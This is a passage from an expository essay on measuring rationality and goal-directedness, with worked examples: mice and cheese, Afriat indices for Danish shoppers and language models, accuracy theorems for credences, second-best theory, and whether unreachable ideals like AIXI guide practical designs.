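The score depends on which goals we consider. When the mouse's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for each utility function in some class and take the highest. The table shows the effect of adding goals about being at the left end of the corridor to those about the cheese.

| What the mouse does | Goals about cheese only | Goals about cheese or about being on the left |
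|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the class of utility functions includes every function of the mouse's own moves and what it has seen, every mouse that doesn't act randomly gets the maximum score. The twitching creature posed the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. But if the class leaves out a system's goal, the system can look aimless.

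They tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind blows it towards a cliff. When they replaced more of the agent's moves with random ones, its score fell towards 0, whether or not the measure was given the goal. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when it was calculated for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the best-fitting goal was to reach only those.

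Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think problems like this are unavoidable. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we could always add another condition to the goal. They also consider a maze with two mice, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

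That is right if "objectively" means without first choosing a list of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this, since they describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But two people who agree on the mouse, the corridor and the cheese will both calculate 0.19. A definition that uses the score therefore has to include the list of possible goals.

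### Penalising complicated goals

Another way to deal with goals tailored to fit a system's behaviour is to allow them but give them less weight, as Laurent Orseau and colleagues did in 2018. MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as comparing two explanations of the behaviour. One is that the system is an agent that pursues some utility function but sometimes acts at random, and the other is that it is "just a device". The score is the probability that the first explanation is right. Simpler utility functions start with more weight, as simpler environments do in AIXI, so a goal that consists of a thousand specified twitches starts with very little.

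The advantage of this over a fixed list is that nobody has to guess the goal in advance. But an exact version would be uncomputable for the same reason as AIXI's mixture, and a utility function's simplicity depends on the reference machine. Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that is easier to compute. They compare two ways of producing a policy at random. The first draws a policy directly, with every policy equally likely. The second draws a reward function and then takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is the probability that the second way produces the system's policy, divided by the probability that the first way does.

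If the mouse never acts at random, it has four possible policies: go to the cheese, avoid the cheese, always go left and always go right. Drawing a policy directly gives each a probability of ¼. If rewards can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, half of all reward functions favour getting it and half favour avoiding it. Going to the cheese and avoiding it then each score ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, while always going left scores 0. But if we allow a separate reward for each move in each situation, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal, so each scores 1. A loose choice of rewards again gives every policy the same score, but that score is now neutral instead of the maximum.

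Nobody can calculate these probabilities in realistic cases, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to guess how a policy was drawn. They generated 10,000 toy worlds with ten states and four actions, and gave the classifier optimal policies in half of them and random policies in the other half. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which optimal policies did less often.

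They also tried the method on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. They trained some copies on every word fragment of some maths solutions, and others on one randomly chosen fragment per solution, as a stand-in for an agent whose rewards are rare. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even after the models had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the classifier detects how a model was trained, but it is much weaker evidence that the copies with rarer feedback had more of a goal, because that was an assumption of the experiment.

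None of the three measures separates a system's goals from its abilities. A mouse that always follows its nose, when its nose is right only 80% of the time, scores 0.19. A mouse with a perfect nose that loses interest in cheese on some days gets the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a remedy that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. Everitt's team measures a system's abilities in controlled tests, then works out the best it could do on the task with those abilities and compares its behaviour with that. The mouse with the poor nose would then get the top score.

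### Scores for real shoppers

De Bona and Staffel cite many psychological experiments in which people's credences were incoherent, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, calculated Afriat's index for 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of everything they bought in 2015. The average was 0.51, compared with 0.97 and 0.99 in two earlier studies of grocery purchases.

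Crawford and Pless think most of the gap comes from the number of observations. They used daily purchases and had an average of 129 observations per household, whereas the earlier studies added up purchases by month, which left about 25. More observations can only lower the index, so there is probably less of a difference in how well Danish households shop than the index suggests. Crawford and Pless regard daily data as an advantage, because people choose day by day and monthly totals can hide mistakes.

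Missing prices are a bigger worry. A household bought about 490 different products over the year but only about eight on each trip, so on a typical day 98% of the prices it faced were missing from the data. Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a price drawn at random from those recorded for the same product, then calculated the index. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The random prices could easily make a household's choices look contradictory when they were consistent at the prices it actually faced.

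Crawford and Pless interpret 0.51 as households wasting nearly half their day-to-day budgets. That seems too strong even if the prices are right, because the worst chain of purchases sets the index, so a household could shop sensibly on nearly every day of the year and still score 0.51. There is better evidence that the differences between households are real. People who reported more stress and worry about money had higher scores than others in similar circumstances, and Crawford and Pless argue that an artefact of the data wouldn't be related to people's feelings.

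The low scores also seem to conflict with Crawford and Tian's finding that random shoppers nearly always pass when there are many goods. The difference is probably that their random shoppers spread their money over every product. A household that buys only eight of 490 products concentrates its spending, which makes contradictions possible. So even the score that random shopping would get depends on how we define "random".

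### Scores for language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers have tested them in most of these ways. Andrews reviews the results. In 2023 Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to divide budgets between two goods in four kinds of task, which involved risk, time, food or sharing with others. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's scores in similar experiments.

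A program that always spends half the money on each good would score exactly 1, so a high score is less impressive than it sounds. Andrews also notes that the tests used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. The score also depended on the prompt. A 2025 study by Wen found that models became substantially less consistent when told to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. It isn't obvious whether a model playing two roles is one system or two, and Andrews recommends testing consistency only within a role.

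Tests of the axioms of expected utility have given mixed results. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models largely satisfied the axioms, although some of their apparent goals were unappealing. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence and found widespread violations, but models that reasoned more before answering did much better. These findings may not conflict, because "largely" and "widespread" can describe the same score, and because the result depends on which options the researchers ask about. A test that makes a model pick one option from every pair also guarantees that its choices are complete, whether or not the model has a way to compare the options.

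Forecasts are easier to check. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as A, not-A, "A and B", and A if B happens. They scored the answers by how much an opponent could be sure to gain by exploiting the inconsistencies. Andrews reports that they found substantial inconsistencies, even in models that reasoned at length, and that more consistent models made more accurate forecasts.

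The choice of questions matters here as well. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would pass every check on A and not-A. It would also pass a check on A, B and "A and B", since all three could have probability 0.5 if A and B always happen together. It would fail only when asked for the probability of A if B happens, because multiplying that answer by the probability of B gives 0.25, and the model had answered 0.5 for "A and B".

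Training can change these scores. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained models to make better forecasts and found that the models' answers also became more consistent, although the training didn't reward consistency. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models failed to update their beliefs correctly on new evidence, but improved greatly after training on the predictions of a program that did. Andrews proposes using the scores themselves in training, by penalising a model for sure losses or for an Afriat index below 1. This would require only the model's replies to made-up problems, not a set of correct answers. To make the penalty harder to avoid, Andrews suggests using more goods and more varied settings than people would tolerate. According to Crawford and Tian's results, however, adding goods would make the test easier to pass unless the number of budgets also rose sharply.

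Goals are the hardest to score. Everitt and colleagues found that a language model's goal-directedness differed measurably from its performance, and that the measure carried over from one task to another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises more doubts about relying on behaviour. It reports that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the experimenter can design new environments and the agent behaves the same way in them, sees everything relevant and pursues its goal optimally. Agents built from language models probably don't meet these conditions, so the study also searches the model's internals for representations of the goal.

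## Checking that being closer to the ideal is better

Getting closer to an ideal of rationality may bring no benefit until the ideal is reached, just as a bridge that spans nine-tenths of a river is no more use for crossing it than one that spans half. If all the benefit of coherent credences comes from perfect coherence, someone who is slightly incoherent is no better off than someone who is wildly incoherent, and there is no point in measuring the difference. Anyone who proposes a score for rationality therefore has to name something valuable and show that systems with better scores have more of it. Philosophers have worked hardest on this for credences, where the valuable thing is usually accuracy.

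### The shortest way to coherence

A simple measure of a credence's error is its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A has a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether A is true or false. The nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, have a total error of 0.50 either way. Halfway there, at 0.55 and 0.55, the error is 0.505. Each step towards coherence therefore reduces the error, and this person can take it without knowing whether A is true.

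De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that this works for any incoherent credences. If we move the credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones, every point along the way has a smaller error than the starting point, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The move can also reduce what an opponent can win. In this example, the sure loss with £1 tickets falls from 20p to 10p halfway, and to nothing at the end.

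For squared error, the reason is geometrical. Each pair of credences is a point in a square, with the credence in A as its distance east and the credence in not-A as its distance north. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from (1, 0), which represents A being true, to (0, 1), which represents A being false. A pair's error is its squared distance from whichever end is true. The shortest route to the diagonal meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the error is the squared distance to the nearest point on the diagonal plus the squared distance from that point to the true end. Moving straight towards the diagonal reduces the first distance and leaves the second unchanged, so the error falls whether A is true or false. With more sentences, the diagonal becomes a solid with many corners. The argument still works because the lines from the nearest point to the original point and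 to any corner never form less than a right angle.

The result depends on how we measure error. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5 also have an error of 1, so they are no better. Unsquared error also rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain would expect an error of 0.48 from announcing 0.6 but only 0.4 from announcing 1. A measure is *strictly proper* if anyone with coherent credences expects a smaller error from those credences than from any others. Squared error is strictly proper, and the theorem covers only measures that are strictly proper and meet a few technical conditions.

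The measure of distance also has to match the measure of error. If someone's credences are 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and distance means the total change in both, then 0.4 and 0.6 are as close as 0.5 and 0.5. But moving to 0.4 and 0.6 raises their squared error from 0.52 to 0.72 if A is true.

### Comparing two people

The theorem applies to points on a single path, so it compares each person only with a slightly corrected version of themselves. It doesn't rank people with different opinions.

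| Credences in A and not-A | Squared distance from coherence | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

If A is true, the incoherent person in the top row is far more accurate than the perfectly coherent person in the bottom row. The incoherent person could have done better with 0.8 and 0.2, but only by 0.02, which is tiny compared with the accuracy lost by being confident in something false. No other measure of incoherence would avoid this, because incoherence depends only on how someone's credences fit together, while accuracy also depends on the world.

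However, the 0.02 does have a meaning that applies to any two people. It is the largest reduction in error that the person in the top row could have been certain of getting, whether or not A is true. The same holds for credences of 0.6 and 0.6, which have an error of 0.52 in both cases. The two possible errors of any pair of credences average at least 0.50, so no pair has an error below 0.50 in both cases, and a reduction of more than 0.02 can't be guaranteed. In general, for strictly proper measures of this kind, the distance to the nearest coherent credences equals the largest gain in accuracy that someone could have been certain of getting.

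A lower incoherence score therefore always means less wasted accuracy. To conclude that the person with the lower score is better, we also need *Graded Accuracy Dominance*, the principle that, of two people, the one who gives up less guaranteed accuracy is in some sense epistemically better. If this principle is true, all comparisons of incoherence are meaningful; otherwise, some are not. The main support for it is an analogy with ordinary choices, where someone who turns down a guaranteed extra £90 seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a guaranteed extra £1.

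The analogy is appealing but doesn't prove the principle, which relies heavily on the phrase "in some sense". Someone with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.6 in not-A could reduce their error by 0.125 whether or not A is true, more than six times as much as someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. Yet if A is true, the first person's error is smaller (0.37 against 0.52). The score measures a fault that people could correct without learning anything new. That seems worth measuring, though avoiding this fault is usually a small part of having good beliefs.

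### Joshua's coin

The smaller sure loss is supposed to show that approximating coherence also has practical value. Konek objects that people who are harder to exploit don't necessarily make better decisions. In an example from the philosophers Easwaran and Fitelson, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails.

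Suppose Joshua has to choose between two bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 4 |
| Bold | −1 | 6 |

Given the real chances, the bold bet is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6 on average, and the cautious one is worth 3.8. If Joshua goes by his credence in heads, he picks the bold bet, and if he goes by his credence in tails, he picks the cautious one. After he moves to 0.5 and 0.5, he picks the cautious bet either way, because it now seems to be worth 3.5 and the bold one 2.5. Nobody can exploit him any more, but he has given up the credence in heads that would have led him to the better bet.

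Joshua should have kept his credence in heads at 0.2 and raised his credence in tails to 0.8, matching the known chances. His expected squared error would then be 0.32, compared with 0.50 if both credences were 0.5. Moving only halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 would give him credences of 0.35 and 0.35, while moving halfway to the known chances would give him 0.2 and 0.5. An opponent with £1 tickets could win 30p from him in both cases, but his expected squared error would be 0.545 in the first and only 0.41 in the second.

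This is consistent with the accuracy theorem, which describes a change that is certain to help even someone who knows nothing else, whereas Joshua does know something else. The philosopher Jim Joyce made a similar point about accuracy, that if 0.5 and 0.5 are certain to be more accurate than Joshua's credences, this is a reason to criticize his current credences but not a reason to adopt 0.5 and 0.5. Konek acknowledges that Staffel doesn't offer the shortest path as general advice on how people should correct themselves.

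The objection that sure loss is a poor measure of practical value is harder to answer. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 are slightly exploitable, but given the coin's real chances, they guide every choice between two bets on it at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do, and some choices better. A conspiracy theorist's credences can be far from the truth and still be safe from Dutch books, as long as they are perfectly coherent.

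Konek therefore suggests measuring guidance directly. For each choice between two options, we calculate how far short of the best available result a credence leaves someone, then average these shortfalls over the choices the person might face. Konek proves that this average is a strictly proper measure, so incoherent credences always give worse guidance than some coherent ones. But a change in credences that improves guidance may not improve accuracy. A single change is certain to improve both only if the two measures are similar enough, an assumption Konek calls the *Similarity Postulate*. For two well-known measures, the logarithmic and spherical scores, no small change to credences of 0.9 and 0.2 is certain to improve both. Konek does not fully defend the postulate, so the claim that approximating coherence helps with both belief and action still depends on which measures we choose.

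### What happens when people learn something

A ranking of people by the coherence of their credences may change as they respond to new evidence. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that such a ranking shouldn't depend on luck. If Ben is more coherent than Ada, and both respond to a coin toss by the same method, the way the coin lands shouldn't make Ada more coherent than Ben.

In Babic's example, Ada and Ben don't know θ, the coin's chance of landing tails. Each has a curve that shows how their credence is spread over the values of θ from 0 to 1. The area under a coherent curve is 1. Ada's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area, and Ben's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π. After the toss, both multiply their curves by the probability of the result, which is 1 − θ for heads and θ for tails.

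| | Area under Ada's curve | Area under Ben's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 |

Ben starts out closer to coherence than Ada. If the coin lands tails, he stays closer, but if it lands heads, Ada becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes him.

The example leaves out the last step of a normal Bayesian update, which is to rescale the curve so that its area is 1 again. Without this step, even a coherent person becomes incoherent. For example, a flat curve at height 1 has an area of 1 before the toss and ½ after it, however the coin lands. Babic omits the rescaling deliberately, because it would remove the incoherence that the score is supposed to measure. Rescaling makes every curve with a finite area coherent after a single update, so the only remaining question is whether a curve can be rescaled at all, which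 isn't a matter of degree. Babic concludes that degrees of coherence are incompatible with ordinary Bayesian updating.

That seems right, but it doesn't tell us which to give up. De Bona and Staffel keep the degrees and change the updating. Their alternative, *tolerant conditionalization*, favours plans for responding to evidence that don't add to the sure loss someone already faces. Suppose Jane and Clara both have these credences about tomorrow:

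- 0.9 that it will snow
- 0.1 that it won't
- 0.4 that it will snow and the train will run
- 0.4 that it will snow and the train won't run

Each woman's credences in the two snowy possibilities add up to only 0.8, so an opponent can take a sure 10p from either of them with stakes of up to £1. If it snows, Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 that the train will run, which leaves her sure loss at 10p. Clara plans to have 0.3, which raises hers to 23p. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would have been as good as Jane's.

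Anyone who follows a plan like Jane's ends up with coherent credences, so a lucky coin toss can't put one such person ahead of another. But the method applies only to finite lists of credences between 0 and 1, not to curves like Ada's. Statisticians use curves with infinite area, often to represent no information, and Babic argues that banning them would cause other problems. A flat curve for one description of an unknown quantity can turn into one with infinite area when we describe the same quantity differently.

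### Three cars

The accuracy theorem compares finished credences, but real systems need some method of producing them, and a more coherent method can be a worse one. Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of someone choosing between three automatic cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

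Someone who always buys the cheapest car picks B over A, C over B and C over A. These choices are transitive, but the buyer gives up a star and a half of safety to save $400. It seems more sensible to ignore price differences below $1,000 and go by safety when prices are that close. A buyer who does this picks A over B and B over C. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so they pick C over A, and their choices form a cycle that no utility function can represent.

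Whether the cyclic choices are better depends on how much safety is worth to the buyer. Suppose each star is worth $1,000, so that A is the best car overall and C is the worst. Someone who always takes the cheapest car then gets all three pairs wrong, and the mistakes cost $3,600 in total. Someone who ignores small price differences gets only the last pair wrong, which costs $1,800. But if a star were worth $200, the cheapest car would be the right choice every time.

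In the example, a third method achieves both coherence and quality. If a buyer subtracts $1,000 per star from each price and takes the car with the lowest result, they get every pair right and their choices never form a cycle. The flat-hunting program did the same thing with 50 attributes. Thorstad answers that people often can't take everything into account, so it makes sense to look at more information only when a decision is close. This is a good reason for a person to tolerate some cycles, but it means that the trade-off exists because effort is limited. A system with more computing power could make choices that are both better and more coherent.

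Something similar can happen with beliefs. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by going through a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, and stopping when one city is ahead by two clues. Thorstad shows that this person's beliefs about three cities can form a cycle, with A judged larger than B, B larger than C, and yet C larger than A, so at least one of these beliefs must be false. Someone who goes by the first clue that differs between the cities will never contradict themselves in this way, but they can get all three comparisons wrong.

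### How general is the trade-off?

Thorstad claims that accuracy and coherence often conflict, and gives two main reasons. One is that people do better with a variety of methods, which may disagree. Suppose a shopper carefully compares two cereals, chooses the muesli, and then keeps buying it out of habit. Over the next few months the muesli boxes shrink and their price goes up. When the shopper compares the cereals again, they switch to granola. Nothing has changed since they bought muesli the week before, so the two choices are inconsistent. A shopper who never reconsidered would be consistent, but would keep buying muesli after granola had become the better choice.

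The other reason is complexity. A creature that can use more information has to decide what to consider, so it may judge the same thing differently on different occasions. Thorstad cites reports that animals make fewer incoherent choices than people do, and that nobody has credibly documented any incoherence in plants. This is weak evidence for a trade-off, because plants make few choices that could conflict.

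The trade-off is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which guarantees that anyone with incoherent credences can become both more coherent and more accurate by moving straight towards the nearest coherent ones. Thorstad points out that the theorem is about credences, considered separately from the thinking that produced them. It assumes that someone can move to the nearest coherent credences without any time or effort. For 300 complicated sentences, finding those credences is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, and the time might be better spent on gathering evidence. If a correction takes no effort, the person should make it, but a method that prevents the need for corrections may take more effort than it is worth.

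Nobody knows how common the conflict is. Thorstad's case consists mostly of constructed examples, and there is at least one set of measurements against it. Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. That result doesn't refute Thorstad's claim, because a more capable model may be better at both. To test the claim properly, someone would have to make one system's methods more coherent without giving it more computation, and see whether its accuracy fell.

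### Fixing one fault out of two

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a more general reason to doubt that getting closer to an ideal is an improvement. Their *theorem of the second best* shows that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best option.

Imagine a town with a single paint factory. Each tin costs £20 to make and does £30 of damage to the river. The first tin is worth about £100 to its buyer, the next £99, and so on down. The town benefits most if the factory makes 50 tins, because further tins are worth less than the £50 they each cost to make and in damage. The town has two faults. The factory has no competitors, and nobody charges it for the damage. The table shows the net benefit to everyone in each case.

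| | No charge for damage | £30 charge per tin |
|---|---|---|
| One factory | 40 tins, £1,200 | 25 tins, £937.50 |
| Several competing factories | 80 tins, £800 | 50 tins, £1,250 |

With both faults, the town does almost as well as it could, and only fixing both would be an improvement. The factory keeps its output low to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If the town brings in competitors without charging for the damage, output doubles and the benefit falls by a third. If it charges for the damage but leaves the monopoly in place, the factory makes too little paint.

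If the town can't break up the monopoly, its best policy is to pay the factory £20 for every tin. The factory then makes 50 tins, and the benefit is £1,250. A subsidy for polluting would make no sense in the ideal town, and it is the right policy here only because of the monopoly. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states the general point that when a system has two or more faults, removing one may not help and adding another may. The paper is sceptical about the theory's usefulness and compares it to filling imaginary boxes.

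The theorem doesn't imply that partial improvements usually make things worse. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when people can't find the true optimum, the best policy under quite general circumstances is to satisfy the ideal conditions one at a time. Lipsey (2012) rejects this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of a change depends on the context. In the paint example, anyone who knows the costs can work out the effect, but no one can work it out from the list of ideal conditions alone.

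### Second best in belief

The theorem's proof is about maximising a quantity under constraints, so the theorem isn't restricted to economics. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies it to the choice of moral and political principles. *The Epistemology of Second Best* (Lawson, 2022) applies it to knowledge in law. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* argues that the formal model fits the division of research among many people and some Bayesian problems.

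De Bona and Staffel give a numerical example, although they don't present it as a case of second best. Suppose Jane's credence that it won't snow is now 0.2 and her other credences are unchanged. Her credences in snow and no snow add up to 1.1, and her credences in the two snowy possibilities still add up to only 0.8. By the Bayesian rule for *conditional* credences, Jane's credence that the train will run if it snows should be her credence in "snow and the train runs" divided by her credence in snow, which is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44.

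If Jane obeys this rule, an opponent can take about 14.4p from her with stakes of up to £1. If she breaks it and has a conditional credence of 0.5, the opponent can take only 10p. The rule goes wrong because it uses her credence of 0.9 in snow, which is one of the faulty ones. In the nearest coherent set of credences, her credence in snow is 0.8, so the conditional credence is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

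A related question is whether people should allow for their own mistakes. Suppose two equally careful friends add up a restaurant bill, and one gets £43 while the other gets £45. A perfect reasoner who got £43 would ignore the disagreement, but a person who sometimes makes mistakes probably shouldn't, even if £43 is right. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo treats cases like this as second-best problems, with a primary standard of believing what the evidence supports and a secondary one for people who know they are fallible. Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to agree that people should compensate for their fallibility, but points out that distinguishing the two standards only allows for this view and isn't an argument for it.

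Jane's case is compatible with the accuracy theorem because the theorem is about moving straight toward the nearest coherent credences, which changes all the faulty credences together and in proportion. Jane starts obeying the rule for conditional credences but keeps her other faults. Her case shows that if a score counts how many axioms a system satisfies, the system can raise its score through changes that leave it worse off. A score based on distance from the ideal avoids this problem if the distance matches something valuable, such as accuracy, but even then only changes along the right path are certain to help.

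## Deciding what an unsatisfiable definition can still be used for

A definition that no real system meets can't distinguish agents from non-agents, and getting closer to it isn't always an improvement. But unreachable ideals are often useful. Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine of 1824 would have to run infinitely slowly, yet it shows that no engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than half of its heat into work. An engineer whose engine reaches 35% efficiency between those temperatures therefore knows that it can improve by at most 15 percentage points.

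### Five uses

Carnot's engine is both a benchmark and an upper limit. An ideal of rationality might serve as either, or in three other ways, and each use has its own requirements:

- As a *benchmark*, the ideal needs a score that an evaluator can work out, and falling less far short of it has to be better. The system under test doesn't have to be able to reach it.
- As an *upper limit*, it has to do at least as well as every real system at the task in question. Anything it can't do is then impossible for everyone.
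- As a *target*, it needs a method of getting closer that pays off in the time available.
- To *explain* why one design works better than another, it has to imply something different about the two designs.
- To *describe* real systems, which is one of the two purposes Wentworth distinguishes, it has to match what they do fairly well, at least in some situations.

In cryptography, logical omniscience works well as an upper limit on what an eavesdropper can work out. Suppose Ann wants to send Bob a yes or a no. The two of them have tossed a coin in secret, and Ann reverses her answer if it landed heads. An eavesdropper who sees "yes" learns nothing, because Ann would have sent "yes" half the time whichever answer she meant. Knowing every theorem of mathematics wouldn't help, so no eavesdropper will ever break the scheme by thinking harder. But a scheme that a logically omniscient eavesdropper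 could break may still be safe from real ones. Such an eavesdropper could read any message that relies on RSA, whether or not a real one can.

### The best of all practical strategies

A weather office has three forecasting programs, which put tomorrow's chance of rain at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The office trusts them equally, so it forecasts the average, 0.53. If it rains, the office multiplies each program's weight by the chance that program gave to rain, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. They become 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. Over any number of days, the office's forecasts give the whole sequence of actual weather at least a third of the probability that the best program gave it. This advice is useful because the office can follow it and none of the three programs was already doing so.

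Now suppose the list contains every program that fits in one kilobyte. Nobody can run them all, so nobody can follow the rule. A small program that averages three forecasts is already on the list, so the rule no longer gives any special reason to average.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2018, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, that most ideals of rational belief resemble the second list:

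1. Take the class S of all strategies that a real agent could carry out.
2. Define a rule R: use the evidence so far to find the best strategy in S and follow it, or follow an average weighted by past performance.
3. R does about as well as the best strategy in S, because it has access to all of them.
4. R usually isn't in S itself, because searching through every practical strategy isn't practical.
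5. Any agent that somebody builds is a single member of S. It runs one strategy and ignores the rest.

In Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses to learn, S contains computable predictors and R is uncomputable. In logical induction, S contains efficient traders and R is far slower than any of them. Nostalgebraist also includes logically omniscient Bayesian reasoning as an example, but admits that it fits the pattern less well.

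If this is right, the ideal can't explain why one real design works better than another. Averaging several models and preferring simple ones probably help, but a program that does both is still just one program in S. The ideal accounts only for the extra advantage of doing these things on a scale no program can manage. Factoring shows this even more clearly. Trial division and the method Weis used on RSA-896 give the same factors, but trial division would take vastly longer. A logically omniscient reasoner needs neither method, so the ideal has no bearing on which is better.

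Nostalgebraist also objects to saying that a good program "approximates" such an ideal. A strong chess player will often choose the same move as the rule "consult every possible chess player and weight their moves by past results". But the player consults nobody, so the rule doesn't explain the move. A joke version of this mistake is the theory that rationality means doing the most rational thing and remembering to drink water. Most rational behaviour fits this theory, and it seems to predict drinking water whenever that is a good idea, but the first half alone accounts for both successes.

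### Cutting a perfect search short

A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* replied with a counterexample from chess, where a practical design does seem to come from an impossible one. Searching every line of play to the end would produce perfect play but is infeasible. Searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning, for instance by counting pieces, is a decent way to play.

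Nostalgebraist answered with an analogy to the many series that add up to π. Cutting any of them short gives an approximation, but some approximations are much better than others. One simple series is 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + ⋯. Another comes from John Machin's 1706 formula, which combines two series of the same general kind.

| Terms used | Simple series | Machin's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.18326 |
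| 3 | 3.46667 | 3.14162 |
| 5 | 3.33968 | 3.14159268 |

Five terms of Machin's formula approximate π more accurately than the engineers' fraction 355/113, while the simple series needs 3,748,630 terms to do so. Machin's formula needs far fewer terms because they shrink much faster. Both series converge to π, so having π as a limit can't explain the difference.

In chess, a table of the correct moves in a billion positions is also a cut-off version of perfect play. But a billion is a tiny fraction of the legal positions, so if the table's positions were picked at random, a program would almost never find its current position there. Looking a few moves ahead works because of facts about chess that a perfect player wouldn't need, such as that the side with more pieces usually wins.

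This answers the claim that perfect play explains good play, but it doesn't show that the ideal was useless to the designer, who got from it the idea of looking ahead and checking the opponent's best replies. Chess also differs from the kilobyte of programs. A perfect search goes through moves, not chess programs, so a program that looks three moves ahead isn't among the things it searches. Nostalgebraist allows that an ideal can have practical implications if, as in chess, its search space is small enough to leave out something feasible.

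AIXI contains both kinds of search. Its planning searches through actions and percepts, much as a chess program searches through moves, and designers can cut it short in the same way. Its learning searches through every program, and the argument applies in full to that search. Monte Carlo AIXI cuts the planning short but replaces the set of all programs with simple models that somebody had to choose.

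What an unsatisfiable definition can be used for also depends on how much computation its smallest useful version needs. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move ahead for each side means checking roughly 1,200 positions. A mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed could do that and beat some beginners. AIXItl is also a limited version of an impossible ideal, but it is far too slow to be useful even if it considers only programs of up to 100 bits.

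### Knowing where to look when a design fails

Another commenter defended exact theories as a starting point for engineers. A depth camera records a scene as a cloud of points, and a robot may need to work out from two such clouds how its camera has moved. The exact problem is very hard. But if an engineer assumes that one cloud is mostly a shifted and rotated copy of the other, a fast method works. The robot pairs each point with the nearest point in the other cloud, finds the movement that best lines up the pairs, and repeats. If the robot later gets lost, the engineer can check the assumptions one at a time. For example, somebody may have walked through the room, so that part of the scene moved separately.

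This seems useful, and more so than calling the less computationally demanding method an approximation. It requires a list of the assumptions that connect the exact theory to the program. For AIXI, the most productive assumption is that the world is a *Markov decision process*, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. When a program based on this assumption fails, one obvious check is whether it can observe everything that matters, which Monte Carlo AIXI couldn't in Pac-Man.

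*What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, a post that defends AIXI as a practical tool, concedes that Markov decision processes are less elegant and general than AIXI but have probably been far more useful. They are decades older than AIXI, so the Markov assumption didn't come from it. Nostalgebraist thinks useful ideas typically come before the formal theory that describes them. People preferred simple explanations long before Solomonoff gave the preference a formula, and neural networks didn't come from Bayesian first principles, although researchers can give a Bayesian interpretation of much of what makes them work afterwards.

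### Ideals that belong to their own class

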